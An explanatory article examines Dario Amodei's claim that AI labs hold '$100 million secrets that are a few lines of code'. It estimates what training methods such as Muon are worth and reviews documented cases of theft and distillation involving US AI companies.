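# Dario Amodei on "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code"

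## What did Amodei say, and what was he asking for?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a cofounder of Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models. On 10 March 2025 he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and said that US AI companies hold "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the think tank's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said he was "sure that there are folks trying to steal them" and that "they may be succeeding". He therefore wanted "more help from the U.S. government" in defending the companies.

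The remark came near the end of a half-hour interview with Michael Froman, the Council's president, before about 150 people in the hall and 350 online. Froman had asked for the main elements of the plan that Anthropic had just sent to the new Trump administration. Amodei listed six, three on security and three on economic opportunity. The first was export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China and some other countries. The second was government testing of AI models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. The third was espionage, which Amodei introduced as "something we haven't talked about" and covered in seven sentences. He then moved on to drug approval, electricity supply and jobs, and Froman opened the floor to questions without following up on espionage.

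### What a thief could take

An AI company makes a model in a training run. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips process a huge amount of text and other data, while a program gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called model weights, to improve its predictions. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

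An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method or setting that makes a model better, or makes it cheaper to train or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research institute RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" instead. The term covers new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques that improve a model after its main training run, and tricks that make a finished model respond faster. It excludes the weights, the raw data and whatever is already public.

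Some of these methods are too large to memorize. A company's complete training system, for example, may take tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that others can be passed on through a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. This supports the part of Amodei's remark about length, but they did not try to put a value on any particular theft.

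Someone who steals the weights of a leading model immediately has a working product without doing any research, but has only that one model, which will become outdated. In February 2025, a month before the Council event, Amodei said that running a stolen model is fairly easy but that using it to develop the next one is "substantially more difficult", because its makers tuned it to their own computers. Someone who steals a method still needs chips, data and good engineers to build a model with it, but can apply it to every model they train from then on.

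Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of adjusting a model according to people's ratings of its answers. They point out that a spy who learned of it before publication would have gained no model, but could have made every later model much more usable. The two kinds of theft overlap somewhat, since someone who studies stolen weights may be able to work out some of the methods behind them.

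### What the words commit him to

The transcript is marked "uncorrected". In the sentence about $100 million secrets, Amodei began with "many of these algorithmic secrets" and then restarted with "there are". He may have meant that many such secrets are worth $100 million, or only that some are.

He also did not explain the figure. It could be the cost of finding the secret, including salaries and failed experiments, the money a company saves on chips by knowing it, or the price a rival would pay. These amounts can differ widely. A researcher may find a method cheaply, by luck, and save an employer a fortune, while the method's market price would collapse as soon as somebody published it. Amodei also uses this round number for other things. Earlier in the same conversation he spoke of the time when models would cost "100 million, a billion, $10 billion to train". In 2023 he had agreed that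 $100 million was roughly the right order of magnitude for the leading models of that year. If he had the same scale in mind at the Council, a few lines of code would be worth about as much as an entire 2023 model, but he did not make the comparison.

Amodei was more careful about who was trying to steal the secrets than the headlines suggested. He called China "known for large-scale industrial espionage", and the implication was clear. But he referred to the people trying to steal the secrets only as "folks", and he accused no government, company or person of a particular theft. He was certain that people were trying, but said only that they might be succeeding. He didn't mention a specific incident, date or stolen item.

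We can't infer much from that silence, because a company may not know it has lost a secret, particularly one small enough to memorise, and has reasons to keep quiet if it does. Amodei could hardly have given an example of a $100 million secret without revealing it. But for the same reasons, outsiders can't check his claim. He is well placed to know, but he also runs a company that would benefit from the protection he was requesting, so the remark on its own is testimony about what he believes.

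### Earlier versions of the idea

Amodei had been saying much of this for a year and a half. In an August 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how Anthropic had kept the design of its models from leaking when competitors had not. Amodei credited limits on who knew about each "compute multiplier", his term for an innovation that makes training more efficient and so acts like having more chips. Only employees who needed to know about a multiplier were told of it, so very few people could leak all the secrets, though many could leak one. He described this compartmentalization as standard practice for intelligence agencies and resistance cells. Anthropic had introduced it only in the preceding months, and he urged other companies to do the same.

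Patel then asked whether the secrets of building a model were like the blueprint of a nuclear weapon, which spies could carry across a border, or like skill in biology, much of which is tacit knowledge that people gain by practice and never write down. Amodei's answer is the closest precedent for his 2025 remark. He said that some things are "like a one line equation" and others are more complicated. He added that if everybody in a company of a thousand people knew every secret, he could guarantee that the company had both a leaker and a spy.

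Amodei said Anthropic wanted an attack on its model weights to cost more than training an equivalent model, but had not yet reached that goal. On whether Anthropic could hold out if a state made stealing the weights its top priority, he said, "No. They would succeed."

The suspicion that thefts may already be happening also goes back to this interview. Patel said ordinary security seemed to work well enough for technology companies, since his Gmail had not leaked. Amodei answered that there might be many attacks nobody knows about, with the thieves quietly using what they took. He mentioned the recent hacking of senior US officials' email through Microsoft, and concluded that once something is valuable enough, somebody steals it. He was arguing from how spies generally behave, and "they may be succeeding" seems to rest on the same reasoning.

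Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had written about "algorithmic secrets" before the Council event, in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* published in June 2024. He argued that protecting these secrets was more urgent than protecting the model weights of the time, because a thief who took GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe" would gain little. He wrote that many of the secrets could be explained in a short conversation, and that labs could keep them from a determined state only with government help. He also suggested that a Chinese lab might offer $100 million to an employee who knew them. Amodei did not mention Aschenbrenner, and the matching figure may be a coincidence.

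By early 2025 Amodei was also looking to the government for help. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, the 5 February episode of the podcast *ChinaTalk*, Jordan Schneider (2025) reminded him of his prediction that a determined state would succeed. Amodei now thought the United States could hope for a lead over China of two years at most. He said that keeping state spies away from the most powerful models for that long would be "quite challenging", but possible with help from US government counterintelligence and from the models themselves, which would become good enough at cybersecurity to help guard their own weights.

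Schneider doubted that the government could be relied on, since it had failed to keep the emails of Gina Raimondo, who had recently been commerce secretary, out of Chinese hands. It was a good objection, but Schneider immediately went on to ask how much tacit knowledge a thief would need to exploit stolen weights, and Amodei answered that question without addressing the objection. Amodei was now proposing to rely on institutions that had trouble protecting their own secrets, whereas his 2023 remedy was something companies could do themselves.

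### DeepSeek and the request to Washington

Washington was paying attention that winter because of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. R1 came close to the best American models at what looked like a very low cost. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers short of chips were learning to use them more efficiently.

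Amodei took the opposite view in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling for years, and that DeepSeek was roughly on the trend. However efficient training becomes, a company with more chips can still build a better model than one with fewer. On this view, efficiency makes the controls more important because a company can do more with each chip.

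If a better method can replace extra chips, a country that cannot buy the chips can make up part of the shortfall by stealing the method, and customs checks will not catch the theft. At the Council, Amodei called DeepSeek the first Chinese company able to "produce the same kind of engineering innovations" as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Engineers that skilled can put a stolen method to use, which makes theft a more pressing concern, but they also have less need to steal because they can find methods of their own. Amodei credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" and did not accuse it of theft. He declined to take a position on reports of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

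Froman was asking about the proposals Anthropic had submitted on 6 March, four days before the talk, to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) put testing first and export controls second, the reverse of Amodei's order on stage. Lab security was third in both. The company wanted the government to work with AI developers on their defences, for example by sharing intelligence about threats and speeding up security clearances.

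Later in the evening, Alan Raul, a lawyer in the audience, asked how AI companies deal with the intelligence agencies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Amodei said that Anthropic already spoke to national security officials when it was worried about a digital attack or an "insider threat", meaning an employee who steals or leaks. He said the submission was about "making this more formal", so that the government would do it "as a matter of course".

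In the document's pages on lab security, however, Anthropic wrote about finished models and did not mention the few lines of code from the speech. It warned that the theft of even one leading model "could significantly harm the entire export control regime", since the thief would obtain the product of chips that the United States had refused to sell. It asked for technical standards to keep weights encrypted even while a computer is using them. Some of the proposed measures, most obviously vetting and counterintelligence, would protect both models and methods, but encrypting weights does not stop an engineer from remembering a method and telling someone else.

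### How the press retold it

News reports soon made the remark stronger than it was. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reported that Amodei assumed spies had already obtained sensitive information, but he had said that they "may be" succeeding. It also reported that he explicitly named China as the country spying on AI companies, when he had described China's reputation and left the listener to draw the conclusion. The same article misreported his forecast about programming, saying that AI was already writing 90 percent of code, when Amodei had expected that in three to six months.

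Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats to US* kept the words "may be succeeding" but misreported other points. It described the secrets as "valued at $100 million", which settles a question Amodei had left open and suggests that somebody had appraised them. It also said he called for stricter regulation to protect "patented innovations". He had asked for help against spies, and patents are irrelevant to that. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a number of years, but the inventor must publish how it works, so a spy could look up any code Anthropic had patented. A trade secret has legal protection only for as long as its owner keeps it secret.

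## Can a few lines of code be worth $100 million?

Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek offers a way to test the $100 million figure, because it puts numbers on the compute multipliers he had described in 2023. In his example, a 2x multiplier lets a company spend $5 million on a model that would otherwise have cost $10 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, most of them small (about 1.2x), some about 2x, and occasionally one of about 10x.

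If a training run costs C and a company finds a method with multiplier m, it can train an equally good model for C/m. It saves

C − C/m = C(1 − 1/m).

A method that makes a run 1.2 times as efficient saves a sixth of its cost, or $100 million on a $600 million run. A method that doubles efficiency saves half, so it saves $100 million on a $200 million run.

A method can't save more than a training run costs, so it can be worth $100 million only if the run is expensive enough or the method is used repeatedly. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train, so no method could have saved $100 million on that run. But a method could save that much on the larger training budgets he described at the Council on Foreign Relations. Methods can also save money on running a finished model. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei mentioned weeks in which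 Anthropic made its models about 20% more efficient to run. For a company that spends $600 million a year on running its models, that would save about $100 million a year.

Amodei's essay argues that companies usually spend the savings on a smarter model, because smarter models are worth so much. A rival without the secret would have to spend mC instead of C to keep up, so we can value the secret at the difference, C(m − 1). This is $100 million for a 1.2x method on a $500 million run, or for a 2x method on a $100 million run.

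The cost of finding a method is separate from the savings it brings. Amodei wrote that AI companies own far more chips than their headline models need, and that they use the rest to develop ideas and to repeat large runs that went wrong. Suppose a company tries fifty ideas at $2 million each and one works. That idea cost $100 million to find, even if it takes five minutes to type in, and a thief avoids paying for the forty-nine failures. We shouldn't simply add this cost to the savings, because a sensible rival would pay no more for the secret than it would cost to find it independently or do without it, whichever is cheaper.

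### A published example

The secrets are hidden, so the best available test is a published method. In 2024, Keller Jordan and colleagues released Muon, an optimizer, which is the part of a training program that determines how to change the model's weights. After each batch of text, the program calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors. The optimizer turns the gradient into changes to the weights. For years the usual choice was AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's change separately, based on that weight's recent gradients.

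Muon instead treats a whole grid of weights, a matrix, as one object. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, give its rule in three lines:

```
Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ
Oₜ = NewtonSchulz(Mₜ)
Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηOₜ
```

G is the new gradient, and M is a running total of gradients in which older ones fade at a rate set by μ. W is the weight matrix, and η is the step size.

The middle line does the unusual work. A matrix of changes pushes the weights in many directions at once, usually very strongly in a few of them and weakly in the rest. The Newton–Schulz procedure brings all these strengths close to 1, so that the model also learns along the weak directions. It does so by applying one formula five times:

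X → aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.

The procedure fits in about fourteen lines of Python, and an engineer could easily memorise it.

Liu and colleagues work at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. When they trained larger models on more text, Muon's advantage shrank, partly because some weights grew too large. They fixed this with two changes to the last line:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η(0.2 · √max(A, B) · Oₜ + λWₜ₋₁)

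The term with λ shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The square root, in which A and B are the matrix's height and width, keeps updates similar in size across matrices of different shapes. With both additions, Liu and colleagues reported, Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the computation, a multiplier of about 1.9. On a $200 million run, that would save $96 million. Moonshot's contribution to the rule was a scaling factor and one extra term, so this may be the closest published match for Amodei's description.

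Other researchers have measured smaller gains. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimizers, tuning each with equal care. None was more than 1.4x as fast as AdamW, and the advantage of the best ones fell to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters (essentially weights), the largest size in the study. They blamed many of the earlier 2x claims on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing one number in a widely copied recipe, the learning rate η, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model.

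*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) likewise found that Muon needed only 10–15% less text than AdamW, a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.2. At 1.1x, a $200 million run saves $18 million, and a run would have to cost $1.1 billion to save $100 million. The Newton–Schulz step also takes up 2–17% of total training time, depending on the set-up, according to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a faster version. At 10%, the step would cancel a 1.1x gain almost exactly.

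The decline with size may partly reflect poor settings. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady gain of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when researchers tune the settings for each size. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on models of 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, and it kept improving with larger batches of text while AdamW did not.

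Companies have also risked their training budgets on it. The developers of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, list two Chinese examples: Moonshot's Kimi K2, which uses a variant, and Zhipu AI's 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V4. These examples don't show how large the gain is, but 1.4x seems a fair guess, and a gain of that size saves $100 million on a $350 million run.

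Jordan's group published the idea for Muon, so nobody had to steal it. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, then did the expensive work of making it run at scale and gave away the code. If Moonshot had kept its changes private, they would have been the kind of secret Amodei described.

### "That's not how software works"

Many technically minded readers found the remark absurd. In the comments on Slashdot's story *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, one reader with long experience of proprietary code wrote "That's not how software works. At all. Ever." and said he had never seen anything close to it.

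He is probably right about most software, whose value is spread over a lot of code. Training a model is different because a fairly short program controls months of work by very expensive machines, and one line may affect the whole bill. Another Slashdot reader similarly replied that a neural network's design can be very concise and that training "goes nowhere" without the right one.

The Chinchilla rule is an even shorter example than Muon. In 2020 Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI published advice on how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text, and they favoured larger models. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion. This comes to about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one), which a spy could easily memorise.

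Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that the switch made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 computing budgets. A gain of that size would save $100 million on a run that would otherwise cost about $137 million. The estimate assumes that developers had been following the older advice, which is unclear for many models.

### Where the gains come from

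The Chinchilla rule was exceptional. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same score. Most replacements increased the computation needed by a factor of less than 2, and many by a factor of less than 1.5.

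The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7x, but the actual gain was 7.9x. So a thief who already has several good methods may get less from the next one than its owner did. For the same reason, nobody can value a company's secrets by adding up what each would save on its own.

Most of the historical gain seems to come from two changes whose value grows with the size of the run, the Chinchilla rule and the move from LSTMs to the transformer. LSTMs are an older design that reads text one step at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest score and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to 2023 budgets gives a factor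 of about 350. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

That is a long extrapolation from models of at most 29 million parameters, and small errors in the trend would change the result considerably. The study also could not cover methods that companies keep secret. Still, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. It estimated the transformer's gain at 20–50x, while the methods that help at any size gave up to 3.5x combined. In its small test models, the methods that depend on scale made performance worse.

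The two largest gains on record were therefore public almost from the start. If the remaining secrets are mostly ordinary, a typical one is worth $100 million only to a company that spends at least several hundred million dollars on training.

### Would others soon find it anyway?

Another complaint on Slashdot was that if the secret is only a few lines long, "other bright people" will work it out without spying. Amodei's own figures partly support this. He said at the Council that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, general progress matches a multiplier of m in log m / log 4 years, or about seven weeks for a 1.2x method and six months for a 2x method.

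| Multiplier | Cost of a run on which it saves $100 million | General progress that it equals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | $1.1 billion | about 4 weeks |
| 1.2x | $600 million | 7 weeks |
| 1.4x | $350 million | 3 months |
| 2x | $200 million | 6 months |
| 10x | $111 million | 20 months |

These leads are short, and they get shorter as the field speeds up. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed gains that work out to about 2.1x a year. At that slower pace, a 1.2x secret equals three months of progress and a 2x secret equals eleven months.

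But a short lead can be worth a lot of money. A large training run lasts weeks or months, so a secret may pay for itself on one run before anyone else discovers it. General progress doesn't automatically erase the lead either, because a company that keeps up with everyone else and also has a 1.2x secret stays seven weeks ahead until its rivals find that method or a substitute.

Competitors sometimes find a secret quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which Amodei wrote "essentially replicates" OpenAI's work. He thought several companies could make such models at that point because the technique was new and still cheap to apply. However, DeepSeek may not have worked out the technique independently, since it reportedly trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

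Bright people may also lack the chips they need to recognise a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose value grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a shortage of chips makes such methods harder to discover as well as harder to use. Small experiments can also hide flaws, as they did with Muon, which looked good until Moonshot trained larger models. For a lab with few chips, the most useful secret to steal might be which ideas still work at full size. I think this is the best reply to the Slashdot objection, though it applies only to methods that need expensive tests.

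### What the thief still needs

One Slashdot reader observed that if you need a $100 million machine to try out the secret, you still need the machine after stealing it. The formula likewise implies that the same few lines are worth most to the companies that already have the most computing power, because the saving rises in proportion to C. A 1.2x method saves $167 million on a $1 billion run but less than $2 million on a $10 million run. The gap is wider if the multiplier itself grows with scale, as the transformer's did.

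However, dollar savings can understate a method's value to a Chinese lab. An American company could buy more chips instead, but export controls may stop a Chinese lab from doing so. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that its problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. For such a company, a 1.2x method is like having 20% more chips, which it could not otherwise get. The company would still be far behind a rival with ten times as many.

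The thief needs "the talent as well", as Amodei told Patel in 2023. With Muon, that includes tacit knowledge about settings. Wen and colleagues found that even similar optimizers can need very different settings, so copying them from one optimizer to another can spoil the result. It also includes knowing where not to use Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports better results when one component of a model stays on AdamW. Some of the knowledge is about engineering. AdamW can update each weight separately, but Muon needs the gradients for a whole matrix, which may be spread over many chips, so Moonshot had to write a new system to collect them.

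Good documentation can reduce this barrier. Moonshot designed its version so that engineers could reuse the settings they had already tuned for AdamW, and it released the code for large clusters. A stolen line comes with no such help, and a team that applies it badly may get 1.1x instead of the 1.4x its inventors got. Hiring one of the inventors would bring both the line and the know-how, which is one reason rival companies offer researchers so much money.

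## Is anyone stealing these secrets?

Amodei's remark suggested that a foreign state was trying to take short, valuable training methods. As of December 2026, no public case clearly shows a state taking such a method. Since 2022, people have taken many other things from AI companies, including chip designs, internal discussions and millions of answers from a model. Some of these people seem to have acted for themselves or for an American rival.

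### An engineer at Google

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Over the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then began founding his own. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

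The documents described hardware and software for training and running models: Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, the software that lets chips exchange data, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. A competitor could use such plans to train models more cheaply, but only after building the hardware. At two thousand pages, the documents were also too long for anyone to memorise.

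Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's promise, in his application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. His lawyer replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts.

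Seven months later, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts and upheld the rest, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he saw no sign Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, whereas the Justice Department had called it "a calculated breach of trust".

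On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The restitution doesn't measure what the secrets were worth, because Google still has them. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

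In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups. Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law covers anyone who engages in or benefits from a significant theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions don't require a link to the Chinese state, so they don't contradict the judge.

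The case does show how easily an insider can copy documents. Ding copied them for eleven months and was still working at Google eight months later. But he took many engineering documents rather than a few lines of code, and prosecutors could not prove that he took them for a government.

In another case, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Such files could well include training methods, so they may be closer to the secrets Amodei had in mind. The claim remains an allegation, and it concerns competition between two Californian companies.

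### A break-in at OpenAI

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

This is probably the public case closest to Amodei's description, since a forum where researchers discuss their work is a likely place to find a method that fits in a few lines. However, OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. It has not published the messages, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained anything worth $100 million.

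In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff and board about the break-in, but not the public or the FBI. The public found out more than a year later, and only because people spoke to a newspaper.

State-backed hackers do steal commercial code. In 2010 Google announced that Chinese hackers had stolen some of its source code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a group with apparent links to Russian state espionage that stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. Anthropic could describe the operation because the hackers had used Claude. These thefts make a similar attack on an AI company's training methods plausible, but neither is an example of one.

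### Copying a model by questioning it

Most of the accusations since early 2026 have concerned distillation, which requires no break-in. A developer sends a strong model, the "teacher", a large number of prompts and saves the answers. The developer then trains a weaker model, the "student", to produce the same answers. If x is a prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

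L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. As L falls across many examples, the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher would, including on prompts that were not in the collection.

The formula needs only the teacher's answers. Two companies could train equally good models, one with AdamW and the other with Muon, and the answers would not show which optimizer each had used. Distillation can therefore copy what a model does without revealing its maker's training methods. It can still make those methods less valuable, because a rival that can copy the results cheaply needs them less.

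In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Anthropic's grounds for blaming the company |
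|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | request data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, use of software tools, computer vision | request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of software tools | request data, infrastructure and timing matched its product plans |

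In some prompts, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would give a student model worked solutions to learn from. They also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A lab can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The lab then uses judgement that Anthropic paid to develop, but it still has to supply its own training system.

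MiniMax's behaviour shows the difference between copying a model and stealing a method. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that copies answers must come back for each new release, whereas one that had stolen Anthropic's training methods could have reused them on its own next model.

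The reported scale then grew. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter dated 10 June 2026 in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so we can't add the totals. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies, according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station WDEZ.

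On 8 September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, jointly warned that Chinese companies were distilling the leading US models, as *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) summarises it. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Nukta's *China says US accusations of AI theft are groundless*. The Associated Press (2026) reported that they dated the activity to "at least late 2024" and said it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Saying that the government probably knew about the companies' copying is a much weaker charge than saying that it directed them.

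### How good is the evidence of distillation?

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters on either occasion, but the Chinese government has replied. In July 2026, after American officials accused Moonshot of copying US models to build its new Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. In September it called the agencies' claims groundless and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly.

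Many American commentators were unsympathetic too. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. This is a fair point about Anthropic's consistency, but it doesn't affect whether the Chinese companies did what Anthropic says.

The attribution deserves more scrutiny. Anthropic claims "high confidence" based on internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that saw the same behaviour, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also says that the resellers mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which must make it harder to tell whose traffic is whose. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion too, because the same post argues that distillation strengthens the case for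 export controls. The agencies' warning supports the attribution, although the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them.

The evidence makes large-scale copying by Chinese labs likely. How much it helped them is less certain, because the number of exchanges measures the labs' effort rather than any improvement in their models. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three companies in the February report, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

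Distillation may also not count as theft under the law. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission in April that it was uncertain whether US laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) distinguishes distillation from the theft of weights, algorithms and tacit knowledge, all of which he thinks China may also want.

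### What Anthropic gave away by accident

The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports that Anthropic itself released about 500,000 lines of source code in March 2026 through a packaging error. The code belonged to Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding with Claude. It runs on a customer's computer, sends requests to the model and carries out the commands that come back. Because it works with a finished model, it doesn't need to contain the training methods, and the entry mentions only proprietary technology and internal plans.

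According to Lohn, the leak did reveal one of Anthropic's defences, a routine for poisoning models that tried to copy the product. Knowing about the routine could help a rival avoid it, but not train a better model from scratch. Half a million lines of this code may have been worth less to a competing lab than a good optimizer that fits on one page.

### Secrets that leave legally

Publication is the simplest legal route, as with Muon. Hiring is harder to judge, because researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Trade secret law forbids them from sharing a former employer's secrets, but California, where most of the leading US labs are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A new employee who recommends a particular setting may be using general skill or repeating a secret, and may not be sure which.

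In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, the sum that Aschenbrenner had imagined a Chinese lab might pay. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that such terms were for a small number of senior people. Offers this large show that companies put enormous value on what a few researchers know and can do, but they aren't a measure of what any one secret is worth, since the employer is also paying for years of future work and for the damage to a rival.

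China also recruits researchers. Lohn describes talent programmes that offer them rewards, and a coercion campaign called Operation Fox Hunt. He adds that American policies have driven some foreign researchers away. A scientist who moves to Beijing and talks freely could give a Chinese lab more than a stolen file would, and no crime has occurred if the scientist shares only general expertise.

Lohn also expects know-how to become easier to steal, because companies are writing down how they work so that AI agents can use the information. A hacker may soon be able to copy knowledge that a rival once had to hire experienced people to get.

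### Why a theft might leave no trace

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said in October 2026 that he was 90 percent certain there were Chinese spies in OpenAI and Anthropic, as the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. His opinion carries some weight because someone who has worked at a lab knows how closely it checks its staff. But the figure is a measure of his confidence, and even if he is right, we don't know what the spies have taken, which might be very little at a company that practises compartmentalization.

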